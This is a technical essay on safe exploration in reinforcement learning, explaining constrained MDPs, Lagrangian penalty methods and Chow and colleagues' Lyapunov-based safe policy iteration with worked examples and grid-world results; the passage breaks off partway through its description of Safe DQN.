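# Safe exploration with a known safety function: Lyapunov constraints and action shielding in reinforcement learning

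## What it means to know a safety function

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn this way without doing serious harm in the process. One family of methods relies on a safety function that people supply before learning starts. The function assigns each state or action either a degree of danger or a label saying whether it is allowed.

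At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent chooses an action. For a driving agent, the state might be the car's position and speed, and the action might be how hard to brake. The agent chooses according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. This set-up is called a Markov decision process. A policy's value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards if it follows that policy. Many algorithms estimate these values from experience and shift the policy towards actions with high estimates.

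An agent's early estimates are poor, and if it always took the action it currently rates highest, it might never find a better one. So it explores, for instance by acting at random on one step in ten. Perkins and Barto (2002) point out in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that performance is often bad at the start, that random actions can spoil the results of a policy that is already good, and that with many algorithms performance does not rise steadily, so an agent may get worse after an update. In a simulator, these problems waste only computing time. But an ordinary agent learns that crashes are bad by crashing, and on a real machine a bad trial can break the machine or hurt someone.

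### Limits on the average and limits at every step

The standard formal frame for the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a second kind of cost to the ordinary one. In the version that Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use, the agent pays a task cost c(x, a) for taking action a in state x, and separately a constraint cost d(x) ≥ 0 for being in state x. Write C(π) for the expected total task cost of an episode under policy π, and D(π) for the expected total constraint cost. The agent must then

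minimise C(π) subject to D(π) ≤ d0,

where d0 is the safety budget. Keeping the two costs apart spares the designer from deciding how many metres of progress a collision is worth. It also has a technical advantage, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give as a reason for the popularity of this formulation: D(π) has the same structure as a value function, so the machinery that estimates future reward can estimate future harm as well.

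A CMDP of this kind imposes a cumulative constraint, a limit on an average over episodes. Suppose a warehouse robot incurs a constraint cost of 1 each time it bumps a shelf, and the limit is an average of d0 = 1 per episode. Under policy A, the robot bumps a shelf once in every episode. Under policy B, it bumps shelves twenty times in one episode out of twenty and never in the others. Both policies have D(π) = 1, so both satisfy the constraint, but policy A is much safer if one bump scratches the paint and twenty bring down the shelf. A state-wise constraint is a limit that must hold at every step, so one that forbids bumps rules out both policies.

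The chance constraint lies between the two and limits the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode. With a limit of 5%, policy B passes and policy A fails, although their average costs are identical. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues prefer this form for robots in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because "collide in at most one run in a hundred" is closer to what a roboticist wants than a limit on summed costs.

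One form of constraint can be converted into another, with some loss. The probability that an episode contains a bump is at most the expected number of bumps, as Wachi and colleagues note in a more general form. A budget of 0.05 bumps per episode therefore guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain one, but it also rules out policy B, which already met the 5% limit. *FISAR* (2020) takes the same idea to the extreme, turning a state-wise constraint into a cumulative one by assigning a cost of 1 to every breach and setting the budget to zero. Because costs cannot be negative, an average of zero allows no breaches. The two constraints are equivalent in theory, but a learner that estimates averages from a few hundred episodes cannot distinguish an average of zero from an average of one in a million.

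Researchers disagree about whether safety is more naturally defined over a whole trajectory or at each moment. Chow and colleagues argue for the whole trajectory, citing motion planning, resource allocation and finance. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives cases where the limit has to hold at each moment regardless of chance, such as minimum distances to obstacles and dose limits in radiation therapy. A budget for the whole trajectory seems right for wear, fuel or minor scrapes, where harm adds up, but it is a poor fit for a collision with a person.

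### Five kinds of safety knowledge

"Known safety function" can mean at least five things, and a designer who has one of them may lack the others. The table lists them for a car driving towards a wall at speed v.

| Knowledge | Usual form | For the car |
|---|---|---|
| Bad states | A list of forbidden states, or a constraint cost d(x) | Touching the wall |
| Tolerance | A safety budget d0, or a limit at every step | No contact, ever |
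| Dynamics | A model of how actions change the state | Full braking removes 5 m/s of speed each second |
| Safe set | The states from which some choice of actions avoids harm for ever | Distance to the wall of at least v²/10 metres |
| Baseline policy | A policy already known to respect the limit | Crawl forward and stop well short |

Bad states are usually easy to write down, but the safe set is much harder to specify. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that authors use "safe states" inconsistently, sometimes for every state in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A robot that has stumbled but not yet hit the floor is "safe" in that loose sense, but it is outside the safe set if it can no longer recover.

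At 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it at 5 m/s², the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the wall, a safety function that flags only contact still returns "allowed". But even if the car brakes fully from there, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. The collision became unavoidable when the car passed the 40-metre mark without braking, and the function returned "allowed" at that point too.

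If the road is icy and the brakes can slow the car at only 2 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s becomes 100 metres. A car 60 metres from the wall can no longer stop in time, even though hitting the wall is as bad as before and the safety function on bad states is unchanged. A description of the bad states can't reveal this difference, because only the dynamics have changed. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) explains that, in deterministic systems, the practitioner chooses the unsafe states, and those states and the dynamics together uniquely determine which other states are safe and which are irrecoverable.

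Defining the safe set is easier than computing it. A one-line formula gives the set for the car, but a walking robot has dozens of interacting variables and no such formula. One alternative is to look ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that once failure is inevitable, it happens within a fixed number of steps. A perfect planner that looks further ahead than that can therefore avoid the irrecoverable states as well as the bad ones. For the car at 20 m/s on a dry road, looking four seconds ahead is enough. The planner still needs a sound model of the dynamics.

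Another short cut is to use a baseline policy. If a policy is known never to crash from certain states, those states belong to the safe set, and no model is needed to conclude this. This knowledge is partial, because a driver who always crawls shows little about what is possible at 20 m/s. A policy that only stays within a cumulative budget shows even less, because single episodes can still end badly. Chow and colleagues assume a baseline policy "without loss of generality" and give as an example the policy that minimises the constraint cost. The assumption is mathematically fair, but an agent that does not know the dynamics would have to explore to find this policy, before it has the baseline that is supposed to make exploration safe.

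Methods differ largely in which of these items they require. The Lyapunov method of Chow and colleagues requires a constraint cost, a budget and a baseline policy. A shield removes or replaces actions that could lead to a breach of a given rule, so it requires that rule and a simplified model of the dynamics.

### Penalties and prices

Most engineers would first try the simpler approach of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent enters a bad state. This needs no new algorithm, but the right penalty is hard to find. In experiments reported in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), agents with small fixed penalty weights, such as 0.1 and 0.2, had high violation costs on the plant's temperature limits. *ROSARL* (2023) shows that the smallest penalty that yields safe behaviour depends on the environment's randomness and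 size, which the designer may not know.

It is hardest to set a large enough penalty for failures that the agent can delay for a long time. Learning algorithms usually discount the future, so a crash that is certain but distant counts for less than an immediate one. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) solves a small example exactly and finds that the minimum penalty grows in proportion to exp(T/τ), where T is the time to failure and τ is the time constant of the discounting. This factor is about 2.7 when T equals τ and about 148 when T is five times τ.

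Even if the designer chooses a penalty of the right size, it makes only the final policy safe. The agent has to learn about the penalty by incurring it, so it still crashes during training.

The Lagrangian method removes the guesswork about size. It replaces the fixed penalty with an adjustable multiplier λ ≥ 0 and works on the combined objective

J(π) − λ (D(π) − d0),

where J(π) is the expected total reward. For a fixed λ this is ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward reduced by λ times the constraint cost. After each round of training the algorithm updates the multiplier by

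λ ← max(0, λ + α (D(π) − d0)),

with a small step size α. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation: it rises while the agent is over budget and can fall again once the agent is under it. The method attaches to almost any learning algorithm, which is why it became the usual baseline.

The multiplier λ rises only after harm has already happened. Take a budget of 25, an untrained policy that costs 65 per episode, and a step size α = 0.01. Each update raises λ by 0.4. If the agent only begins to avoid hazards when λ reaches 4, ten rounds of training go over budget first. Then λ overshoots, because it keeps climbing until the cost drops below 25. The policy becomes too cautious, λ falls, and the cost rises again. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)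 explains that the multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which control engineers call a pure integral controller, and that such controllers lag behind a system that keeps changing.

Zhang and colleagues trained agents with the Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on simulated robots with a cost limit of 25 and a multiplier that started at 0.001. On five tasks with cars and racing cars, between 47% and 90% of training episodes went over the limit. The constraint allows single episodes to do so, but the average cost over training also exceeded the limit, ranging from about 34 to 84 across those tasks. On four tasks with a many-legged "ant", only 0.2% to 14% of episodes went over. An ant that has not yet learned to walk reaches few hazards, which may explain much of the difference. Their own improved update rule reduced the share on the car tasks to between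 21% and 50%, which would still be a great many violations for a physical robot.

Researchers have known about these problems for years. Chow and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the Lagrangian policy is safe only in the limit of long training. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) added terms that react to the current size of the violation and its rate of change, which damps the swings. A large initial multiplier also helps, but according to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark suite, it may keep the agent from completing its task. In May 2026, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* still described instability as a broadly recognised problem even with a single multiplier.

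Mestres and colleagues agree that common constrained methods generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning, but they offer a method that comes closer. It chooses each policy update to stay within the constraint, and with high probability the violation remains below a small bound after every update. The bound depends on errors in the agent's estimates, and the probability falls as the number of updates grows. These results hold from the first update only if the initial policy is already safe. If it is unsafe, the violation only decays towards the bound. The protection during learning therefore depends in large part on a safe initial policy, and an agent without one still has to do its early learning unprotected.

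### Lyapunov's idea and its first use in learning

A learner would be better off with a test that it can apply before it acts, and control theory has long had one. In the late nineteenth century A. M. Lyapunov showed that one can prove a system stable by finding a function of its state that keeps falling as the system moves. The usual example is energy, which friction drains from a rolling ball until it stops, and one can be sure that it will stop without knowing where. *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto, 2000), an early version of Perkins and Barto's 2002 proposal, recounts that control theorists have used such functions to design controllers since at least the 1950s. In the 2002 paper Perkins and Barto gave a learning agent a few ready-made controllers, each of which lowers a Lyapunov function L by at least a fixed amount Δ per step, and let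 it learn when to switch between them. From a state s the system must then reach its target within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up, even if the agent chooses at random. When the task was to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum, the constrained agent succeeded in every trial and never needed more than 35.2 seconds, while the agent with the least built-in knowledge succeeded in only about half of its first ten test trials. After 20,000 trials the less informed agent was faster, at 18.7 seconds against 21.0, because the constraint ruled out pushing against the pendulum's motion to turn it round faster. Chow and colleagues credit this work as the first use of Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) calls it the earliest, though Perkins and Barto themselves point to quite similar work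 on robot motion planning by Singh and colleagues in 1994. Perkins and Barto's function L came from an engineer's understanding of the pendulum's mechanical energy, whereas Chow and colleagues set out to construct one from a constraint cost, a budget and a baseline policy.

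## Turning a total safety budget into a limit at every state

A safety budget covers a whole episode, but an agent chooses one action at a time, and whether a risk in one state fits the budget depends on the risks the agent takes in other states. For example, suppose an agent starts in state s and can take one of two routes. One passes through a hazard h, which has a constraint cost of 1. The other is a detour through m1 and then m2, which have no constraint cost. The episode ends after h or m2. Each step has a task cost of 1, so the total task cost is 2 for the hazard route and 3 for the detour. The safety budget d0 is 0.2.

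If the agent takes the hazard route with probability p, its expected constraint cost is p and its expected task cost is 3 − p. The best policy within the budget therefore takes the hazard route in one episode out of five (p = 0.2).

The crudest way to set a limit at each state is to divide the budget by the largest possible number of steps and allow that much expected constraint cost per step. In the example this gives 0.2/3, so p can be at most 0.067, a third of the best value. The shares for m1 and m2 are wasted because the agent has no risk to take there. Chow and colleagues use this rule as one of their baselines and point out that it can be much stricter than the original constraint. Their own method also sets a limit at every state, but it lets one state use budget that the others do not need.

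When the states are few and the dynamics are known, a CMDP can be solved exactly as a linear program whose unknowns are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. The computation grows with the cube of the number of states, and Chow and colleagues saw no clear way to extend the approach to an agent that does not know the dynamics. Most reinforcement learning algorithms improve a policy state by state, so a safety limit that also applies state by state fits into them much more easily.

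### The Lyapunov condition

The method starts from a baseline policy, πB. Let D_B(x) be the expected constraint cost from state x to the end of the episode under πB. The baseline respects the budget d0, so D_B(x0) ≤ d0 at the starting state x0. In the example, the baseline always goes round, and D_B(s) = 0.

A Lyapunov function for this baseline is a function L(x) ≥ 0 that equals zero once the episode has ended, starts within the budget, so that L(x0) ≤ d0, and satisfies the following inequality at every other state:

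d(x) + Σ_a πB(a|x) Σ_x′ P(x′|x, a) L(x′) ≤ L(x).

P(x′|x, a) is the probability that action a leads from x to x′, so the double sum is the expected value of L at the next state. L(x) is like the budget an agent has when it arrives at x, which must cover the constraint cost at x plus, on average, the budget the agent will need at the next state.

Now take a different policy π and put it in the place of πB. If the inequality still holds at every state, π respects the whole budget. To see why, apply the inequality first at x0, then at the next state x1, and so on:

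L(x0) ≥ d(x0) + E[L(x1)]
 ≥ d(x0) + E[d(x1)] + E[L(x2)]
 ≥ … ≥ D(π).

Each line replaces the last L with a constraint cost plus the L of the next state. L is zero at the end of the episode, so only the constraint costs remain. Their expected total, D(π), is therefore at most L(x0), which is at most d0.

For a given L, the test at state x depends only on the action probabilities at x, and it is linear in them. If two policies pass, any mixture of their action probabilities passes too. An algorithm can therefore move part of the way from an old policy that passes to a new one that passes, and the resulting policy will still pass the test.

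The condition limits L only on average, so L can rise sharply along a particular path. In the example, L rises from at most 0.2 to at least 1 when the agent moves from s to h. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) derives a limit on how often this can happen: the probability of being in state x at any given step, multiplied by L(x), cannot exceed d0. Since L(h) is at least 1, no permitted policy can reach the hazard with probability above 0.2.

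### Slack and the linear program that places it

The function D_B is itself a Lyapunov function, because the constraint cost still to come equals the cost now plus the expected cost from the next state on. But it is very restrictive, since a policy that satisfies its condition can't incur more constraint cost than the baseline from any state. In the example, it gives L(s) = 0 and L(h) = 1, so the condition at s allows only p = 0, and the spare budget of 0.2 goes unused.

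For deterministic environments, Mhamed and Gu propose loosening the test by keeping L = D_B and letting the left-hand side go up to d0 wherever L(x) is smaller than d0. They show that the permitted set then contains an optimal policy if Chow and colleagues' optimality theorem applies, but it can also contain unsafe policies. Suppose the budget is 1 and the agent can touch one hazard, step off it onto safe ground, and touch a second, with each hazard adding a constraint cost of 1. The baseline can always leave from safe ground at no cost. Each move passes the loosened test because the agent never needs more than 1 to cover that move and a safe exit, yet the total cost is 2. The loosened test doesn't account for the cost already incurred, whereas the original condition does so by not letting L rise on average.

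Chow and colleagues keep the condition and enlarge L instead. They add to the constraint cost an auxiliary cost ε(x) ≥ 0, the slack, and define

L(x) = expected total of d + ε from x onwards, under πB.

The baseline now passes the test at x with ε(x) to spare. For any other policy, the condition rearranges to

Σ_a (π(a|x) − πB(a|x)) Q(x, a) ≤ ε(x),

where Q(x, a) is the expected value of L after action a. The slack at x is therefore the amount by which a new policy may make the expected next L worse than the baseline does. An action that leads somewhere dangerous has a high Q, so the agent can take it only with a small probability, unless it offsets the increase by choosing other actions with a low Q.

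The slack has to fit within the unused budget. If n(x) is the expected number of visits to x under the baseline, the requirement L(x0) ≤ d0 becomes

Σ_x n(x) ε(x) ≤ d0 − D_B(x0).

Many choices of ε satisfy this. Chow and colleagues choose the one with the largest sum Σ_x ε(x), hoping that more slack will permit more policies and so be more likely to include an optimal one. This is a linear program with a single budget constraint, in which each unit of slack at x uses n(x) units of the budget. The solution therefore puts all the slack at the state that the baseline visits least. If the unused budget is 0.2 and the baseline visits that state once in a thousand episodes, the state receives a slack of 200 and every other state receives none.

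In the fork example this rule gives no guidance. The baseline visits s, m1 and m2 exactly once per episode, so all three have the same price, and the linear program is indifferent between them. The choice matters a great deal to the agent:

- With all the slack on s, L is 0.2 at s, 0 at m1 and m2, and 1 at h. The condition at s is p × 1 ≤ 0.2, which permits the optimal policy immediately.
- With all the slack on m2, L is 0.2 at s, m1 and m2, and 1 at h. The condition at s is p + 0.2(1 − p) ≤ 0.2, which holds only for p = 0. The detour already requires the whole 0.2, and nothing is left for the risk at the fork.

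The baseline never visits the hazard h, so slack there uses none of the safety budget, and the linear program can increase it without limit. But more slack does not always permit more policies, because slack at a state also makes moving to that state count for more against the limits at other states. If the designer puts 0.2 on s and adds 1 on h, L(h) rises to 2 and the permitted probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

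Chow and colleagues also give a simpler choice, which avoids these difficulties by making the slack the same at every state:

ε = (d0 − D_B(x0)) / (expected episode length under πB).

When the expected length is hard to compute, they suggest using the largest possible length, which gives a smaller, more conservative ε. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with a discount factor γ, where the constant becomes (1 − γ)(d0 − D_B(x0)). With γ = 0.99, that is 1% of the unused budget at each state.

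A constant ε also suits an agent that has to learn L from experience, because L(x) is then D_B(x) plus ε times the expected number of steps remaining. The agent needs to estimate only the future cost and the number of steps left.

For the fork, the constant is 0.2/3 = 0.0667. This gives L(m2) = 0.0667, L(m1) = 0.1333, L(s) = 0.2 and L(h) = 1.0667. The condition at s is

1.0667p + 0.1333(1 − p) ≤ 0.2,

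so p can be at most 0.0667/0.9333 = 0.071. This is barely better than the 0.067 of the crude rule. The advantage of the Lyapunov method comes from repeating the calculation.

### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

Policy iteration is a standard way to solve a decision problem with known dynamics. One computes the value of the current policy, improves the policy at each state in the light of those values, and starts again. Chow and colleagues' safe policy iteration adds the Lyapunov condition. Each round has four steps:

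1. Compute the expected constraint cost and the expected visits of the current policy.
2. Choose the slack and compute L.
3. Compute the expected task cost from every state under the current policy.
4. At every state, find the action probabilities that minimise the expected task cost, on the assumption that the agent follows the current policy afterwards, among all those that satisfy the Lyapunov condition.

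The new policy becomes the baseline for the next round. The fourth step is a small linear program for each state, with one unknown per action. In ordinary policy iteration the agent can always pick the best action, but here the best permitted choice is often to pick randomly between two actions, as with the 7% chance of the hazard in the fork. The computation in each round grows with the square of the number of states, compared with the cube for the exact linear program. However, safe policy iteration needs many rounds.

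With constant slack, episodes in the fork become slightly shorter as the agent takes the hazard more often, so the expected length in each round is 3 − p.

| Round | Current hazard probability | Unused budget | Slack per state | New limit on hazard probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.0667 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.129 | 0.0439 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 0.117 | 0.083 | 0.0287 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.147 | 0.053 | 0.0186 | 0.166 |

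Each round closes exactly 5/14 of the remaining gap to 0.2, and after twelve rounds the agent is at 0.199. It never exceeds 0.2 on the way, whereas a Lagrangian learner typically would.

Chow and colleagues prove three things about safe policy iteration. The first is that every policy stays within the budget if the initial one does. The current policy always satisfies the Lyapunov condition that the algorithm builds from it, because zero slack is always an option and positive slack only makes the condition easier to satisfy. Step 4 therefore always has at least one permitted policy, and any policy it chooses satisfies the condition and so stays within the budget.

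The expected task cost also provably never rises from one round to the next, at any state. The current policy is again among the permitted choices, so the algorithm can keep the old action probabilities at every state and changes them only where doing so does not raise the expected cost. Repeating this one-step comparison over the rest of the episode shows that the new policy as a whole is at least as good.

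The third result is that the sequence of policies converges, but to get it Chow and colleagues have to add a strictly concave term to the linear program for the slack and a strictly convex term to the choice of policy. These terms break ties, so each step has only one solution. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers asked which terms they meant and whether these would change the solution. The choice does affect the solution. For instance, a small penalty on the squares of the slacks would divide the fork's budget equally between s, m1 and m2 in the first round, and the agent would start to improve.

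None of these results implies that the algorithm reaches the best policy, and Chow and colleagues say that it has no such guarantee. In the fork, an algorithm that breaks the tie in favour of m2 leaves the agent on the detour and faces the same tie in the next round. If it breaks the tie the same way every time, the agent never leaves the detour and learns nothing, even though its policy has all three properties: it is always safe, never gets worse and converges at once.

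Constant slack can also miss the optimum, for a different reason. Suppose both branches of the first fork lead to a second fork, whose detour takes ten steps instead of two, and the total budget for both hazards is still 0.2. The hazard at the first fork saves one step and the hazard at the second saves nine, so the best policy uses the whole budget at the second fork and saves 1.8 steps on average. Safe policy iteration with constant slack instead raises the probability of taking the hazard at both forks in every round. The probabilities approach about 0.097 and 0.103, which saves only about 1.0 step on average. The algorithm never lowers the probability at the first fork to free budget for the second, because doing so would increase the task cost at the first fork, and step 4 treats each state separately. As the unused budget runs out, the slack falls to zero everywhere, and the agent can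 no longer reduce the risk at one fork to take more at the other.

Safe value iteration is a variant that keeps a running estimate of the task cost of each action in each state, instead of computing the full task cost of each policy. In every round it updates the estimates by looking one step ahead, using the best permitted action probabilities at the next state, and then rebuilds L around the policy with the lowest estimated task cost. It begins with zero slack. Chow and colleagues prove that its policies stay within the budget and that its estimates converge. They do not prove that each policy is at least as good as the one before, or that the method reaches the optimum.

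### What the safety proof takes for granted

The proof that every policy is safe assumes exact calculation. Both algorithms need the transition probabilities P(x′|x, a) to compute L and to test each action. Chow and colleagues also built versions that replace these calculations with neural networks trained on experience, but their guarantee holds only as far as the networks' estimates are accurate. One conference reviewer of the paper concluded from the pseudocode that even these versions need a model of the dynamics for the policy update, and thought this might limit their use.

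The guarantee also covers only the policy that the algorithm computes. If an agent also took a random action on one step in ten, the guarantee would not cover those actions. In Chow and colleagues' algorithms for learning agents, the agent explores by sampling actions from the current policy, which is already stochastic, so its exploration stays within the permitted set as long as the estimates are right.

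The theory also assumes that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, whatever policy the agent follows. A second reviewer of Chow and colleagues' paper called this very restrictive. If a policy has any chance of returning to a state it has visited, it has some chance of returning a thousand times, so no fixed limit holds. Taken literally, the assumption rules out any environment where the agent can step back to where it was. The reviewer noted that the paper's own experiments don't seem to satisfy the assumption.

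Chow and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that most learning experiments have time limits, and they say that discounting future costs can replace it. Both answers seem adequate in principle. But to make the time limit exact, the state must include the number of steps taken so far, because the same risk leaves less time for harm near the end of an episode than at the start. With a limit of 200 steps, this multiplies the number of states by up to 200.

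The most practical difficulty is still finding the baseline, because an agent without a model would have to explore without protection to find it. Mhamed and Gu argue that the Lyapunov method therefore needs an additional optimiser, and that this limits its generality.

### The optimality theorem and its assumption

Chow and colleagues do prove that their approach can find the best policy under one condition. The argument begins with a lemma that some slack always makes L equal to the optimal policy's own expected constraint cost. Writing π* for an optimal policy and D*(x) for its expected constraint cost from x, this slack is

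ε(x) = Σ_a (π*(a|x) − πB(a|x)) Σ_x′ P(x′|x, a) D*(x′).

The published proof has the sign of this expression reversed, but this doesn't affect the result because the later steps use only its magnitude. In the fork example, the formula gives 0.2 at s and zero at m1 and m2, the choice that permits the optimum immediately. But computing these values requires knowing π*, the policy the algorithm is meant to find.

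So Chow and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that depends only on how far apart the two policies are. They measure this with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities. It is 0 if two policies behave identically in a state and 1 if they never choose the same action there. Let T be the largest possible number of steps in an episode, D_max the largest constraint cost of a single state, and δ(x) the distance between π* and πB at x. The bound is

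ε*(x) = 2 T D_max δ(x).

If this larger slack still fits within the budget and a further technical condition holds, the permitted policies include an optimal one. The algorithm can find it with ordinary dynamic programming by ignoring all the actions that fail the test. Chow and colleagues describe this as the first result to connect the optimality of a CMDP with Bellman's principle, the rule that lets one solve an ordinary decision problem state by state.

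Their Assumption 1 states how close the baseline must be. Part of it amounts to

δ(x) ≤ (d0 − D_B(x0)) / (2 T² D_max) at every state x.

The T² makes this requirement very demanding for long episodes. Chow and colleagues' standard grid-world test has a horizon of 200 steps, a budget of 5 and a maximum cost of 1. If the baseline has no constraint cost, δ(x) can be at most 5/(2 × 200²) = 0.0000625. In each state, even one the agent almost never visits, the baseline may then differ from the optimal policy in only about one decision out of 16,000. The other part of the assumption can be even stricter. If some policy could stay on obstacles for all 200 steps, the baseline and the optimal policy would have to be identical.

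Satija and colleagues object in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) that one would have to know the distance between the baseline and the optimal policy. A conference reviewer of Chow and colleagues' paper had similarly objected that one cannot verify the condition computationally. The objection seems right. Chow and colleagues conceded most of it in 2018, writing that the assumption is challenging to check without a good estimate of the distance, and repeated this in 2020.

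The algorithms in Chow and colleagues' papers do not use the distance. They replace ε* with the slack from the linear program, or with the constant. Chow and colleagues explain in the 2020 paper that each round can use the previous round's policy as its baseline, so the initial baseline can be far from optimal. As the policy improves, they argue, it will at some point be close enough to the optimum for the theorem to apply. The safety guarantee never depends on Assumption 1, so the objection concerns only how good the final policy is.

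Satija and colleagues need a similar bound, but they apply it to the distance between one policy and the next. A designer can measure that distance and keep it small by taking smaller steps, so the condition is much easier to check. Small steps also make learning slow. At 0.00006 per update, an agent would need about 16,000 updates to switch completely from one action to another in a single state. They too acknowledge that their method may end with a suboptimal policy.

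Updating the baseline is not always enough to make the theorem apply. In the fork, the distance between the current policy and the optimum equals the unused budget, since both are 0.2 − p. With T = 3 and D_max = 1, Assumption 1 requires the distance to be at most one eighteenth of the unused budget. The two shrink together from round to round, so the requirement fails in every round unless the agent is already at the optimum.

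The same holds in general. Let u be the baseline's unused budget and δ the largest distance at any state. Assumption 1 requires that 2T² D_max δ ≤ u. Switching from the baseline's action probabilities to the optimal ones changes the expected future constraint cost by at most T D_max δ at each step, and there are at most T steps. The optimal policy's expected constraint cost therefore exceeds the baseline's by at most T² D_max δ, which is at most u/2.

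So whenever the assumption holds, the optimal policy uses at most half of the budget that the baseline left over. If u is positive, the optimal policy stays below the limit, and the limit does not constrain it. If a riskier policy had a lower task cost, mixing in a little of it would reduce the task cost without exceeding the budget, so no such policy can exist. An agent with no safety constraint would then have the same optimum. If u is zero, δ must be zero too, and the baseline is already optimal. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't help in the cases for which people use a CMDP, where the agent could lower its task cost by taking more risk than the budget allows. For those cases, Chow and colleagues' statement that the algorithms often return a near-optimal policy rests on their experiments.

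## Tests of the Lyapunov method in a grid world

In 2018 Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on a simulated vehicle that must cross a 25 by 25 grid. It starts in one corner and heads for a random cell on an opposite edge. At each step the vehicle moves to one of the four neighbouring cells, but with a probability of 5% it goes to a random neighbour instead. Each move has a task cost of 1, and arriving gives a reward of 1000. The vehicle can drive through obstacles, at a constraint cost of 1 each time. In the standard version, obstacles cover 30% of the grid, the safety budget d0 is 5 and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Each result is an average over 20 trials.

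The shortest route takes between 24 and 48 moves. A route of 36 moves that ignored the obstacles would cross about eleven of them, so the budget restricts the vehicle. Chow and colleagues describe the goal as hitting obstacles at most d0 times, but this budget, too, limits only the average number of hits.

The scoring makes the returns hard to interpret. A vehicle that arrives scores at least 800, even if it takes all 200 steps, and one that never arrives scores −200. The average return therefore mostly measures how often the vehicle arrives, since a detour of 20 moves changes it by only about 2%.

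### Planning with known dynamics

In the planning tests, Chow and colleagues gave every algorithm the exact transition probabilities and varied the share of obstacles from 0 to 0.5. Each method started from the policy with the lowest possible constraint cost. They compared safe policy iteration and safe value iteration with the Lagrangian method, the exact linear program (which they call the dual LP), and two "surrogate" methods, which replace the budget with a stricter rule that is easier to enforce.

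The step-wise surrogate is a crude rule that divides the budget by the maximum number of steps. On this grid it allows 5/200 = 0.025 expected obstacle hits per step. Each obstacle next to the vehicle adds a risk of 0.05/4 = 0.0125 from random moves. With one such obstacle, the vehicle may steer into it at most 1.3% of the time. With three, the risk from random moves alone is 0.0375, which exceeds the limit, so the rule permits no action.

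The super-martingale surrogate comes from a 1998 paper by Gábor and Kalmár. It gives each state a score like the expected future constraint cost, except that every action counts as costing at least d0. If the starting state's score is no higher than d0, the method keeps the policies that achieve the lowest score in every state and picks the one with the lowest task cost. In the fork example, where the budget d0 is 0.2, the hazard scores 1 and the detour scores 0.2. Taking the hazard with probability p scores 0.2 + 0.8p, so only p = 0 passes. The detour's true cost is zero, but the method counts it as 0.2, so the agent can't use the detour to offset the hazard.

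Chow and colleagues plotted the returns and constraint costs but gave no table of values. Both surrogates stayed within the budget, but their returns were hardly better than the starting policy's, as expected from the arithmetic above. Safe policy iteration stayed within the budget and had good returns at every obstacle density. Safe value iteration also stayed within the budget and was near-optimal when obstacles were few, but its returns fell as the density grew. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings but began to exceed the budget at higher densities. Chow and colleagues attributed both safe value iteration's falling returns and the Lagrangian method's budget violations to numerical instability.

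The exact linear program is guaranteed to find the best safe policy, so speed is the only reason to prefer the Lyapunov method in this setting. With n states, m actions and K rounds, the Lyapunov algorithms need on the order of Knm³ + Kn²m² operations, while the exact program needs n³m³. Chow and colleagues timed the Lyapunov algorithms on a larger, 60-by-60 grid, where each round of policy updates took about 25 seconds.

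| Method | Rounds | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | 60 | 1,500 seconds |
| Safe value iteration | 200 | 5,000 seconds |
| Exact linear program | one solution | over 9,500 seconds |

Safe policy iteration was thus about six times as fast as the exact program, whereas the speedup expected from the formulas, ignoring constant factors, is about 240 times. Each round solves 3,600 tiny linear programs at about 7 milliseconds each, and the overhead of calling a general-purpose solver that often probably explains much of the gap. The exact program is the better choice for someone who has the dynamics of a grid this size and can wait three hours. A better argument for the Lyapunov method than its speed is that it can be extended to an agent without a model.

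### Safe DQN and safe DPI

Chow and colleagues built two learning algorithms. Safe DQN adapts the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm in which a neural network estimates the long-run value of each action. Safe DPI is an approximate form of safe policy iteration. In both, the agent stores what it experiences: the state, the action, the two costs and the next state. From these records it trains three networks, which estimate the following for each state and action:

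- Q, the task cost still to come
- Q_D, the constraint cost still to come
- Q_T, the number of steps left in the episode

The agent then updates its policy in four steps:

1. Take the estimated constraint cost D and episode length T at the starting state, and set the slack to ε = (d0 − D)/T.
2. Combine two of the networks into an estimate of the Lyapunov function for each action, Q_L = Q_D + εQ_T.
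3. For each state in a sample, solve a small linear program for the action probabilities that minimise the expected Q, while keeping the expected Q_L at most ε above the baseline policy's.
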